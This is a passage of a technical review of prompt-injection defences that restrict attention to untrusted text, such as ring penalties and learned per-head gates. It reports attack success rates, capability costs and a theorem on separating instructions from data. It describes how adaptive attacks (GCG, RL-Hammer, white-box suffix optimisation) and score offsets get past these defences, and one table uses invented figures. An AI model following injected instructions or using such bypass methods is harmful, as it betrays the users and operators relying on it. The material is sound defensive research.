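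The researchers describe δ only as a large positive constant and treat its value as a tuning detail, but the value determines whether the scheme weakens attention or effectively blocks it. In the equal-score example, the model still gives a long page most of its attention if δ is 5. If δ is 50, a 2,000-token page gets less than one part in 10²⁰, which is effectively a hard mask.

The first stage of training uses 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, exam questions, arithmetic and code, so the model learns to work with the new components. Two extra loss terms push the system and user marks in different directions and make the system mark longer.

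The second stage teaches the model to ignore ring 3. For each example, the researchers had Claude complete the legitimate task from a clean text. They then planted an instruction in the text, labelled it ring 3 and kept the original answer as the target, so the correct answer never depends on anything in ring 3.

They tested four models on unseen examples from SEP, the benchmark on which the training data is based, and on three test sets with different tasks and attack styles. Each cell lists the attack success rates for the original model, a model fine-tuned without the ring components, and the full design.

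| Model | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 40.2 → 0.7 → 0.5% | 33.8 → 13.9 → 0.05% | 84.5 → 6.9 → 0% | 3.3 → 0.06 → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.5 → 0.8 → 0.7% | 21.3 → 2.3 → 0.03% | 24.1 → 8.6 → 0% | 17.2 → 0.3 → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.1 → 0.7 → 0.6% | 34.8 → 3.7 → 0% | 84.5 → 10.3 → 0% | 10.9 → 0.1 → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 → 0.3 → 0.7% | 43.6 → 17.8 → 0.03% | 51.7 → 5.2 → 0% | 35.9 → 1.5 → 0% |

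Fine-tuning alone was enough on SEP, but the rings helped against unfamiliar attacks. The researchers also tested SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injections. With SecAlign on Llama-3-8B, 2.0 per cent of attacks succeeded on SEP, 6.9 per cent on DataSentinel and none on the other two. The DataSentinel rates are all multiples of 1/58, so that set probably has 58 attacks. With no successes in 58 attacks, the true rate could be as high as 5 per cent.

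### What the labels give away

The comparison favours the rings if the labels identify the attack. They do in the training data, where only the planted sentence is in ring 3. The researchers don't specify the labels for the three unfamiliar sets, but in a further test they put jailbreaks in ring 3, like ordinary injections, and the benign task in other rings. SecAlign and the plain fine-tune had no label that singled out the attack. An application with such a label could delete the labelled sentence and reduce attack success to zero without changing the model.

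A fairer test would put the whole page in ring 3 and ask a question about it. The reported utility tests all use AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, which don't require the model to consult an untrusted page. The attack tests don't measure whether the model can use the page either. They count only whether the model followed the injection, so a model that wrote nonsense would have an attack success rate of zero.

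AlpacaEval compared each modified model with its original version, so 50 per cent means equal quality. The full design and the plain fine-tune won 49.5 and 57.1 per cent of comparisons respectively for SmolLM2, 48.8 and 58.1 for Llama, 60.9 and 60.7 for Qwen, and 42.7 and 28.0 for Mistral. Zhang and colleagues call the two versions of Llama statistically indistinguishable. But with 805 prompts, a simple margin of error is about 3.5 points on each figure, so the 9.3-point gap looks real unless their correction for answer length widens the margins a lot.

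They acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate ring 3 content as completely as it suppresses an injection, and suggest splitting retrieved documents into trusted and untrusted rings. The application would then have to decide which documents are safe.

### Removing the penalty

The researchers set the matrix to zero after training to find out which components matter. Attack success rates on Llama rose to 72.0 per cent on SEP, 77.8 on PI-Attack, 89.7 on DataSentinel and 67.6 on Math-Tutor, far above the original model's. They conclude that suppression requires an explicit gate on attention.

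The result has another possible explanation. If the penalty almost hid the planted instructions during training, the model wouldn't have learned to resist them, and removing the penalty would have exposed it to text it hadn't been trained to handle. The researchers didn't train a model with the origin marks but without the matrix, which would have tested whether the marks could work alone.

Skipping the first stage of training barely changed attack success, but it cut the AlpacaEval win rate to between 18 and 29 per cent. Training with only the second stage evidently damages the model's general ability.

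Two adaptive attacks on Llama used the model's weights and gradients. GCG succeeded 50.7 per cent of the time against the original model, 3.2 per cent against the plain fine-tune and 1.4 per cent against the full design. For Neural Exec, which optimises trigger text around an instruction, the rates were 48.4, 19.7 and 1.6 per cent. (The paper's prose gives 47.8 per cent for the original model and 0.87 per cent for the full design.) Both attacks searched for one string that would work on many prompts, which is harder than finding a new string for each prompt.

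An attacker can get past this defence by raising a token's score enough to offset the penalty. The researchers say the defence holds because no wording can change a token's ring, but this attack works without changing the ring. If δ is too large to offset, the attack fails because the model can't attend to the page enough, which also prevents it from using the page.

In the jailbreak test, the success rate fell to zero on all three models, from 8.4 per cent on Llama, 37.3 on Qwen and 41.0 on Mistral. This result covers jailbreaks planted by third parties. Text typed by the user is in ring 2, and the starting matrix doesn't weaken the model's attention to ring 2.

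### The claim of a guarantee

Zhang and colleagues write that the matrix gives a "physical-level separation" and an architectural guarantee, but a finite penalty can't guarantee separation the way a hard mask does. Every ring 3 token keeps some weight, so changing the page's words can change the answer's vectors, and the model would fail Russinovich's replacement test. A very large δ would turn the penalty into a true mask, though, because standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds exp(x) to zero once x is below about −104. Training can also change all 16 entries, and the formula doesn't keep the two penalties negative.

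Their formal goal is weaker than noninterference because it allows ring 3 text to influence the output, as long as the output doesn't reflect that text as an instruction. Like any rule based on levels, the matrix treats a page's facts and commands alike, so only the rest of the model can separate them.

### A gate for each head

Separate gates for each head might preserve more of the page's content, which was also the aim of the attention firewall described earlier. Hung, Ko and colleagues found in *Attention Tracker* that certain heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one during a prompt injection, so a scheme could restrict mainly those heads.

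Shilov and colleagues add log σ(g) to each attention score, where g is a learned number for each head and pair of channels, and σ converts it to a gate between 0 and 1. Every g starts at 1, which gives a gate of 0.73, but equal gates cancel in the softmax, so the model's behavior is initially unchanged. In their illustration of one head after training, the trusted gate is 1, the template gate is 0.9 and the untrusted gate is 0.1.

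They trained only the gates and froze the rest of the model. Llama-3.3-70B has 46,080 gates, and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120B, has 18,432. SecAlign's version of Llama, by comparison, has 349 million trainable parameters. They trained the gates with DPO on SecAlign's examples and labelled the whole data field untrusted, including any facts the user's task needs. Because the task depends on those facts, the gates can't learn to block untrusted text entirely, which Zhang and colleagues' penalties could do.

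### One penalty for every head, tested directly

In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues replaced the learned gates on GPT-OSS-20B with a single penalty on untrusted text, applied in every head and layer. They tested it on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder set of agent tasks, with all tool outputs labelled untrusted. Utility is the share of the user's tasks completed while an attack was present. The learned gates have three rows because they were trained at different learning rates, and higher rates produced stricter gates.

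| Restriction | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| Uniform, untrusted weight × 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| Uniform, × 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| Uniform, × 0.04 | 22.6% | below 0.4% | 2.7% | below 0.4% |
| Learned gates, rate 0.01 | 64.6% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.9% |
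| Learned gates, rate 0.05 | 61.8% | 1.7% | 45.9% | 3.9% |
| Learned gates, rate 0.1 | 59.6% | 1.1% | 38.8% | 0.9% |

The mildest uniform penalty improved utility, presumably because the agent was distracted less often. But a gate of 0.04, or a bias of only −3.3, left the agent almost unable to do AgentDyn's tasks. With learned gates, the agent completed more tasks at similar attack success rates.

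This is the most direct evidence against a coarse rule, but it doesn't test Zhang and colleagues' model. They fine-tuned the whole model with the penalty in place, which might help it adapt, whereas the uniform penalty was added to a model with no further training. The uniform penalty also applied to every reader, so a page's own tokens attended to each other less. Zhang and colleagues' starting matrix doesn't weaken that attention, and weakening it may have caused some of the lost utility. An experiment that applied the penalty only to trusted readers would help to test this.

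### Attacks trained against the gates

RL-Hammer uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to write injections, using only the target's responses. Shilov and colleagues trained attackers on 310 malicious goals and tested them on 100 others, counting a success when the target's first tool call used the attacker's tool. They also tested each attacker on targets it hadn't trained against. The table gives the highest success rate any attacker reached.

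| Target | Undefended | SecAlign | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning effort | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 100% | 82% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Reasoning effort sets how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The headline figure of 10 per cent is for medium effort.

An attacker that rarely succeeds in training gets little feedback to learn from. At medium effort, the attacker trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 3.2 per cent of its training attempts, and an attacker trained against SecAlign did better against the gates. The attacker trained against the gated Llama never succeeded in training, so its failure on new goals is weak evidence that the gates work. At low effort, the attacker trained against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 40 per cent of its training attempts and 36 per cent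 of its tests. The low success rates elsewhere may partly reflect attackers that learned little in training.

The researchers also developed a white-box attack, which uses the model's weights. They had GPT-5.6-Sol revise an attack program through 50 trials against the gated GPT-OSS-20B. The final program optimises a separate 120-token suffix for each injection. On AgentDojo, it needed about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per example to break the gated model on half of the examples, compared with about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ for the undefended model and SecAlign. On InjecAgent, the source of the RL-Hammer goals, the gates also increased the number of operations needed by a factor of a little over three.

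The attack takes little compute in absolute terms. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second at its peak, so 6 × 10¹⁶ would take a minute at best and perhaps several in practice. With a budget of 10¹⁷ operations, the attack broke 90 per cent of InjecAgent examples on the gated model, 95 per cent on the undefended model and all of them on SecAlign. With the same budget, the original program had broken only 2 per cent on the gated model.

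Shilov and colleagues had the resources to run only 20 AgentDojo examples on Llama-3.3-70B. The attack succeeded on 12 with the undefended model, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gated model. The sample is too small to rank the two defences. The researchers don't claim a guarantee, and say that a capable attacker might still succeed.

### Ordinary questions and long conversations

If every token in a prompt has the same label, Llama's gates cancel and the gated model computes exactly what the original model does. Real prompts also contain template tokens, so the match isn't exact, but the gated models stayed close to the originals on standard tests. The few-shot tests in this table include solved examples before the question.

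| Test, with all text trusted | Undefended | SecAlign | ASIDE | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Pro, no examples | 72.0% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Pro, 5 examples | 68.3% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU-Pro, 5 examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | not tested | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K arithmetic, 1 example | 93.7% | 2.0% | not tested | 93.2% |

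SecAlign's version of Llama often answered one of the solved examples instead of the question. When the researchers put each example in a separate turn, its MMLU-Pro score rose from 16.1 to 54.0 per cent, close to the gated model's 55.6. In conversations, it also responded to earlier messages instead of the latest one. When a user asked about Thai food and then requested a cookie recipe, it responded with pad thai. When the user moved on to something else, it went back to the cookie recipe.

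Shilov and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on single-turn data taught SecAlign a shortcut that the gates had too few parameters to learn. The question benchmarks contain no untrusted text, so they show only that the gates preserve performance on ordinary prompts. In each conversation, one of the three turns also included untrusted data, such as the name of the cookies, and the gated Llama still completed nearly every turn.

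### Agents that need the untrusted text

The agent benchmarks depend much more on untrusted text, because the facts an agent needs are in tool outputs. WASP tests a web-browsing agent, and in LLMail-Inject, a model summarises emails that contain attacks from a public contest. Each cell gives results against fixed attacks for the original Llama-3.3-70B, SecAlign and the gated model, in that order.

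| Benchmark | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.7 / 67.0 / 58.5% | 36.2 / 63.9 / 52.4% | 23.1 / 2.1 / 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | 33.7 / 41.7 / 18.3% | 30.9 / 38.3 / 18.4% | 18.5 / 5.4 / 1.4% |
| WASP | 66.5 / 62.7 / 62.2% | 62.4 / 79.8 / 81.4% | 7.6 / 2.4 / 1.4% |
| LLMail-Inject | not measured | 80.2 / 84.6 / 82.4% | 2.1 / 12.7 / 0.0% |

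The gated model had the lowest attack success rate on all four benchmarks and kept most or all of the original model's utility on three. On the fourth, AgentDyn, its utility without an attack fell from 33.7 to 18.3 per cent.

The design of *AgentDyn* suggests why. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built its 60 tasks so that the agent has to revise its plan as it goes. Each task includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent can't avoid, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this sort of replanning. Gates trained to stop a model from following instructions in untrusted text would stop it from following the helpful ones too.

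Shilov and colleagues don't give this explanation for the fall, though they say their approach isn't meant for tasks that require following outside instructions. AgentDyn's tasks are also about twice as long as AgentDojo's and involve more tools, which could have contributed. SecAlign completed more AgentDyn tasks than the original model, so resisting injections doesn't always lower task completion this much. However, attacks succeeded against SecAlign almost four times as often as against the gates.

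On GPT-OSS-20B, the loss of capability depends on how strict the gates are. Without an attack, the model completed 55.0 per cent of AgentDyn's tasks with the mildest gates and 41.7 per cent with the strictest, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model. The researchers' headline results for this model come from the strictest gates, which also cut WASP utility from 56.2 to 41.6 per cent. A developer therefore can't get the best security figures and the best utility figures from the same gates.

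ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of untrusted text, did much worse with tools. The best version that Shilov and colleagues trained completed 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks and none on AgentDyn. It produced no tool output in 79 of the 95. In one case, its output said it was fetching a to-do list, but it never called the tool. It still did well on SEP, with 89.6 per cent utility. Three of the people who developed ASIDE also worked on the gates, and the team tried several versions, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But none of the training data taught the model to use tools with rotated text.

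### Heads that read more untrusted text

Most of the trained heads shift attention from untrusted to trusted text, but a minority shift it the other way. Shilov and colleagues suspected that this minority helps detect injections. To test this, they asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, then switched off the gates in one group of heads at a time.

| Gates in use | Followed the injection | Flagged the injection |
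|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only in heads that read less untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only in heads that read more untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The heads that attended more to untrusted text made the model about two and a half times as likely to report an attack, which makes sense because a model has to recognise a planted command before it can report it. With all the gates on, the other heads outweighed this effect, and the model flagged fewer injections than it did undefended, so an operator who relies on its warnings would learn of fewer attacks.

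The result also matters for detectors that monitor attention. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that Hung and colleagues' method selects only heads whose attention moves away from the user's instruction during an attack. Such a detector could miss useful evidence in heads that respond differently.

Placing gates only in the heads that attend more to untrusted text cut the rate of followed injections about as much as using the full set did, and it improved detection. The smaller set looks like the better choice for this task, but the original model followed fewer than 1 per cent of these injections, so there is little room to compare defences. Shilov and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks only on the full set of gates.

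## Measuring what isolation costs in capability

Restricting attention can make a model worse by removing information that the answer needs or by disrupting a network that learned to work without the restriction. Retraining can repair the disruption, but it can't bring back the removed information. A developer therefore needs to know how much of the loss comes from each cause.

The closest evidence comes from research on saving computation. Assistants that search for documents fetch the same ones repeatedly, and a server could reuse a document's cached keys and values if they didn't depend on the documents before it. The researchers therefore prevent the documents in a context from attending to each other, while the question and answer still attend to all of them. This is usually called block attention or parallel encoding.

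### Why a trained model suffers

A token's vector normally includes information from earlier text. Suppose one document names Ann Lee as the director of a film, and the next gives her birthplace as Leeds. With ordinary attention, the tokens of her name in the second document can attend to the first, so their vectors can carry both facts. If a user asks where the film's director was born, the model may find the whole answer in one place. If attention between the documents is blocked, the model has to find her name in one and then use it to find her birthplace in the other, and it can do this only at the positions of the question and the answer.

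Attention sinks cause a less obvious problem. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, many heads put that weight on the first few tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) compares two 160-million-parameter models on long streams of text. The ordinary model had to keep several initial tokens in its cache to continue predicting well, while the model trained with a dedicated sink token had to keep only that token.

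When a model processes each document separately, the first token of each becomes an attention sink, so ten documents produce ten sinks. *KV Packet* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured attention from the question's tokens in a Llama model and found a sharp spike at the start of every document. *APE* (Yang, Chen and Chen, 2025) found that the keys of different first tokens point in almost the same direction. The paper argues that this similarity helps make it possible for a model to combine separately processed documents, but that the duplicated first tokens also distort its attention.

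The mask is also new to a model that has always been trained with full access to earlier text. Its training never required it to combine facts only at the end.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues helps separate these causes. They trained eight vectors to go before each document and eight to go after it, and left the rest of Llama-3.1-8B unchanged. Tokens in one document still couldn't attend to tokens in another, so any improvement must have come from repairing the boundaries. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, with 1 as a perfect match.

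| Test | Cut alone | With trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Biography (looking up a fact) | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Needle-in-a-Haystack (looking up a fact) | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA (joining facts) | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| MuSiQue (joining facts) | 0.01 | 0.38 |

On Biography, the score after the repair was within 0.06 of perfect, so the inability to read across documents can account for at most 0.06 of the loss. Almost all of the loss came from the boundaries. Some of the improvement may come from practice at the task, because the vectors were trained on the same kind of data as the test. Vectors trained on Biography scored only 0.18 on HotpotQA, lower than the score with the cut alone. The repair also worked less well on longer inputs, recovering 91.5 per cent of the unrestricted score with four documents in 8,000 tokens and 76.5 per cent with 16 in 32,000.

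### Accuracy before and after retraining

In *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, Ma, Wang and Lan (2024) tested the mask on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained to answer questions from ten retrieved passages. They then retrained the model on the same data with the mask in place. Each figure below is the percentage of outputs that contained a correct answer.

| Test | No cut | Cut alone | Cut and retrained |
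|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 73.2 | 42.9 | 72.2 |
| HotpotQA | 74.8 | 42.1 | 72.3 |
| Natural Questions | 61.5 | 48.3 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 | 66.5 | 75.1 |
| Average | 71.3 | 50.0 | 70.0 |

The cut lowered scores most on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from two documents, such as which of two towers is taller. Scores fell least on TriviaQA, perhaps because a model can answer many general-knowledge questions from memory. About 800 steps of retraining then recovered most of the loss on all four tests.

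The model trained with the mask still scores 1.3 points lower on average, and 2.5 points lower on HotpotQA, than the model that had the same training without it. Ma and colleagues describe the masked model's score as a full recovery, but they compare it with the 66.1 per cent that the model scored before it had trained on any retrieval questions.

The choice of baseline matters more in the results of *KVLink* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025). *KVLink* adds up to five "link tokens" after each document, which can attend to that document and all the earlier ones. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B. Every retrained version had the same mixture of training data.

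| Test | Original model | Cut alone | Cut, retrained | Cut, retrained, five link tokens | Retrained without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.6 | 55.7 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 76.2 |
| Natural Questions | 69.4 | 24.7 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.7 |
| HotpotQA | 69.3 | 24.6 | 65.9 | 69.5 | 74.3 |
| MuSiQue | 34.8 | 2.2 | 28.8 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

On MuSiQue, which builds its questions by chaining simpler ones together, the model retrained without the cut scores 41.5. The cut lowers that score by 5.7 points with link tokens and by 12.7 points without them. The version with link tokens still slightly outscores the original model, because the extra training more than made up for the loss.

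Training can also reduce capability independently of the mask. The same model's score on the GSM8K arithmetic test fell from 77.2 to 70.5 per cent in the version with five link tokens. A version retrained without the mask scored 70.0 per cent, so the loss came from the training data.

A model retrained on one kind of task may still fail on another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, ran Ma and colleagues' retrained model on a wider set of tests. It scored 42.9 on questions about a single document, close to the original model's 45.0 without the cut. But on a group of artificial tasks, such as finding which numbered paragraph an abstract summarises, it scored 12.2, compared with the original's 65.7. The paragraph's number is at the start of its block, where the attention pattern is most distorted.

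Block distillation trains the restricted model to match the probabilities of the unrestricted one and puts four copies of a special token at the start of each block to serve as attention sinks. Qwen3-8B scored 67.0 on the artificial tasks without the restriction, 3.7 with the restriction alone, and 67.0 again after distillation. On questions across several documents, its score fell from 40.5 to 17.9 and then rose to 41.8. Summarisation scores barely changed at any stage, falling only from 24.0 to 22.8 with the restriction alone. Training a smaller Qwen model without the special tokens lowered its score on the artificial tasks from 66.3 to 52.3, which is further evidence that sinks matter.

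Where the text is split also affects capability. When Li, Zhang and colleagues split it at the ends of sentences instead of at boundaries chosen for meaning, Qwen3-8B's score across several documents fell from 17.9 to 6.1. A trust scheme that labels many short spans separately could cause a similar drop if those spans can't attend to each other.

Cutting attention between the worked examples in a prompt, with no other change, sharply reduces performance. On Llama-2-7B, Yang, Chen and Chen report an average decline of 49.0 per cent on tasks with such examples, against 4.9 per cent on retrieval tasks. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the restricted model received two to ten times as much text in the retrieval tests. Later examples normally attend to earlier ones, so the model may build up its representation of the task from one example to the next.

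A repair that takes little compute raised accuracy considerably. With the cut alone, four other models averaged 38.3 per cent on GSM8K with eight examples. Putting one shared prefix before all the examples, as a common sink, raised the average to 50.4, and two adjustments to the attention scores raised it to 53.6. After Ma and colleagues' retraining, the GSM8K score matched the uncut model's, but the retrained model still scored 3.2 points lower than the uncut model on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

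The damage also differs between models of similar size. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *KVShareArena*, compared 11 repair and compression methods on five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. They measure the share of a document's benefit that a restricted model keeps:

share kept = (restricted score − score without the documents) / (full score − score without the documents)

With the cut and a correction for each document's position, the models kept an average of 55 per cent on questions about a single document and 21 per cent on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B kept 41 per cent and Qwen3-8B only 3 per cent, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's. *Kamera* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process images, where the cut halves accuracy only when an answer depends on connecting separate pieces of the input.

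All of these models are small by current standards. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) notes that none of the earlier studies it discusses used a model with more than 100 billion parameters. Larger models might be better at joining facts at the end, but these experiments can't show whether they are.

### What carries over to trust levels

In all these experiments, the answer tokens can attend to all the documents. If a hard mask blocks a trusted answer from attending to a web page, its accuracy on facts from that page can't be higher than the model would get from memory or guessing. Retraining might teach the model to say when it lacks the information, but the good results after block attention are no reason to expect more. A finite gate falls between these two cases.

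The results apply more directly when a scheme separates two sources from each other. Suppose set labels prevent the outputs of an agent's bank and calendar tools from attending to each other, but allow an answer labelled with both to attend to both. This is the mask that these researchers tested. After retraining, the agent should be able to look up a balance or an appointment almost as well as before. It would probably lose more of its ability to find the meeting that a payment was for.

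Attention sinks are also a reason to prefer a rule against reading down over a rule against reading up. Under a rule against reading down, every token can read the start of the sequence, as long as the application gives those first tokens the highest level, so the usual sink stays in place. A rule against reading up, like the mask printed in the CIV paper, cuts the page off from that sink. The page's own first token would probably become a sink instead, and the answer would then attend to a context with duplicated sinks, as in block attention.

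Some of the repairs are unsuitable for a security scheme. Link tokens read several documents, so they can carry information from one source to another. CacheBlend, which Shi and colleagues tested, recomputes about 15 per cent of the document tokens with the earlier documents in view. It keeps 44 per cent of the benefit on HotpotQA, but does so by restoring some of the forbidden reads. Retraining, boundary vectors and a trusted shared prefix all keep the documents isolated from one another. Under strict isolation, the 3-billion-parameter model therefore loses the full 12.7 points on MuSiQue.

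None of the experiments blocked the question's tokens from attending to the documents. They therefore don't show how much capability a model would lose if the tokens in a user's follow-up question couldn't attend to an earlier page or summary but the answer's tokens could.

### Choosing a measure

Researchers have used at least five measures to report how much restrictions reduce capability, and a scheme that looks harmless on one can fail on another.

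Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gives to each token of a reference text. Most tokens are easy to predict from their neighbours, and they dominate the average because few tokens carry a fact. Suppose an unrestricted model gives every token of a 1,000-token text a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. A restricted model does the same, except that it gives five tokens, each carrying a fact from a web page, a probability 100 times lower. The average rises by 5 × ln 100 / 1,000, or about 0.023, so perplexity rises by only about 2 per cent, from 2 to about 2.05, even though the model has lost all five facts.

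Output fidelity compares the restricted model's words with those of the unrestricted one. Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence summary of a museum's web page that includes its closing time on Fridays, and the unrestricted model writes:

"The museum is open on Fridays from ten in the morning until nine at night."

The restricted model writes the same sentence with "eight" in place of "nine". Counting each word as a token, 14 of the 15 match (93 per cent), but the one fact the user asked for is wrong. If the model had instead written "Friday hours: 10 a.m. to 9 p.m.", its correct answer would have scored zero because it shared no words with the original. Gupta's figure of 93.1 per cent for CIV therefore can't show whether the model kept the facts that users needed.

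Adding "Yes," to the start of the original sentence would reduce a position-by-position match to zero, because every later word shifts by one. A better method is to give both models the same preceding text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token. Paraphrasing then affects the result less, but an average over all tokens can still hide a missing fact.

A judged win rate, such as AlpacaEval's, doesn't penalize paraphrases and can reflect differences that word counts miss. In Chen and colleagues' tests of long answers, the restricted model scored close to the unrestricted one on perplexity and on word overlap with a reference summary, but judges who saw the pairs in both orders preferred the unrestricted model's answers. A judge without the source page, however, can't check the museum's hours and may prefer a fluent answer that gets them wrong.

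Task accuracy directly measures whether the model's answer contains the needed fact, so it is the best basis for comparing masks. Scoring can be too lenient, however. Ma and colleagues counted an output as correct if a right answer appeared anywhere in it, so an output that listed several guesses could pass. Evaluators also need to score the model on the same questions without the documents, as in Shi and colleagues' formula. Otherwise, answers from memory will make the restriction seem to reduce capability less than it does.

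Agent task completion is closest to what a customer cares about, because an agent may need to find a fact, choose a tool and fill in its parameters correctly. It can expose losses that question tests miss, as it did with the learned gates on AgentDyn. It is less useful for finding the cause of a failure, which could be a lost fact or a malformed tool call. Agent benchmarks also tend to be small. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so a completion rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points. A developer could use task accuracy to design the restriction and agent tasks to decide whether to deploy it.

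### A fair test

A test should place the same needed fact at each trust level in turn. The fact should be invented, such as the entry code for a fictional depot, so that the model can't have learned it in training. One version of the prompt puts the code in the system prompt, another in the user's request and another in a web page. A fourth version splits the information. The request gives the depot's name, the web page lists the code under the depot's number, and a second passage links the number to the name. The tester also runs each prompt without the fact to measure how often the model guesses correctly.

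Position can distort the results, because models often have more trouble finding facts in the middle of a long text. Yang, Hou and colleagues dealt with this on Natural Questions by placing the document with the answer in each of ten positions and averaging the scores. A trust test can do the same with the answer's position within the page. If the labels are in a separate sequence from the tokens, the tester can also change only the text's label without moving it, which separates the effect of the label from that of the position.

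Each prompt should then run again with an injection in the page. The label must cover the whole page, including the needed fact, as it would in a real application.

The comparison needs four models: the original, the original with the restriction switched on, a version retrained with the restriction, and a version retrained on the same data without it. Comparing the two retrained versions shows how much capability the restriction removes. Comparing the original with the version retrained without the restriction shows the effect of the retraining alone.

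The next table uses invented figures to show what such a test might find for a scheme that weakens attention from the answer's tokens to untrusted text. All rows but the last give the percentage of correct answers.

| Where the fact is | Fact removed | Original | Retrained, unrestricted | Restricted, not retrained | Restricted and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4 | 92 | 95 | 88 | 95 |
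| User's request | 4 | 93 | 96 | 85 | 95 |
| Web page | 4 | 90 | 94 | 41 | 76 |
| Split between request and page | 4 | 78 | 86 | 15 | 52 |
| Web page, with an attack | 4 | 61 | 70 | 38 | 74 |
| *Attack success rate* | – | 35 | 28 | 6 | 3 |

In the row for the web page, turning on the restriction lowers the original model's score from 90 to 41 per cent, and retraining raises it to 76. The fair comparison is with the model retrained without the restriction, which scores 94 per cent, so the restriction lowers the score by 18 points. By Shi and colleagues' formula, the restricted model keeps (76 − 4) / (94 − 4), or 80 per cent, of the page's benefit. When the fact is split, it keeps only 59 per cent.

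The rows for the system prompt and the request show almost no loss, so a benchmark made up mostly of questions of these two kinds would show little loss from the restriction. Averaging the first three rows would also hide most of the 18-point loss, reducing it to about 6 points.

The restricted model is more accurate under attack, at 74 per cent against the unrestricted model's 70, because the injection distracts it less often. This gain alone wouldn't justify the restriction, since without an attack the restricted model is 18 points less accurate. It gives more correct answers overall only if more than about 82 per cent of pages contain an attack.

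The restriction is justified only if attacks do enough harm to outweigh the loss in capability. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 requests that depend on a web page, and one page in 1,000 contains an attack. The restricted model follows 3 of the 100 attacks instead of 28, but gives about 18,000 fewer correct answers, or roughly 720 correct answers lost for each attack prevented. That might be a good trade for an agent that can transfer money out of a bank account, but it would be a poor one for an assistant that summarises restaurant reviews.

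When a hard mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the web page, the web page row also serves as a larger version of Russinovich's question test. Accuracy in that row should fall to the 4 per cent that the model gets by guessing.

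## Testing whether the boundary holds under attack

A developer can claim that no path leads from a web page to some protected output, such as the choice of tool, or that the model reads the page but won't obey it. These claims need different evidence. A proof can establish the first, because a complete hard mask blocks every such path whatever the page contains, and Russinovich's replacement test can check that the software matches the proof. Nobody has a comparable proof that a trained network will ignore commands in text it reads. Testers can only search for an attack that works, and an unsuccessful search doesn't rule out attacks they didn't try.

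Two papers from 2026 offer theorems about why training can't supply that proof.

### A theorem about shared embeddings

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, by Pant, Lohani and Kumar, defines a security property called Semantic-Faithful Control. It applies to a model's control outputs, meaning its decisions to refuse, authorise a tool, route a request or write to memory. These may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how the text expresses it. If s is the trusted prefix, u and u′ are untrusted texts with the same meaning, and C gives the probabilities of the control outputs, the property requires

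C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in plain English should also refuse it when someone adds a meaningless string of characters to the end.

The theorem has three premises:

- The positions that determine the control outputs give untrusted text some attention weight.
- The model can infer who wrote a token only from vectors in a space that trusted and untrusted text share.
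- Only training on a finite set of examples pushes the model to treat different encodings alike, while the possible encodings are infinite or too numerous to cover.

To support the premise about shared vectors, Pant and colleagues use a standard result from statistics. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, the best possible guess at a vector's source is wrong with probability

½ (1 − TV)

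Here TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.9, the best guess about which distribution a sample came from is wrong 5 per cent of the time. In an ordinary model, "delete" has the same embedding whoever wrote it, so the input distributions overlap. For later layers, where vectors also carry context, the researchers assume an overlap. Of the five layers they sampled in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 had the largest measured difference between system prompts and user messages. But their statistic can take a moderate value even when two distributions don't overlap, so it doesn't confirm the assumption.

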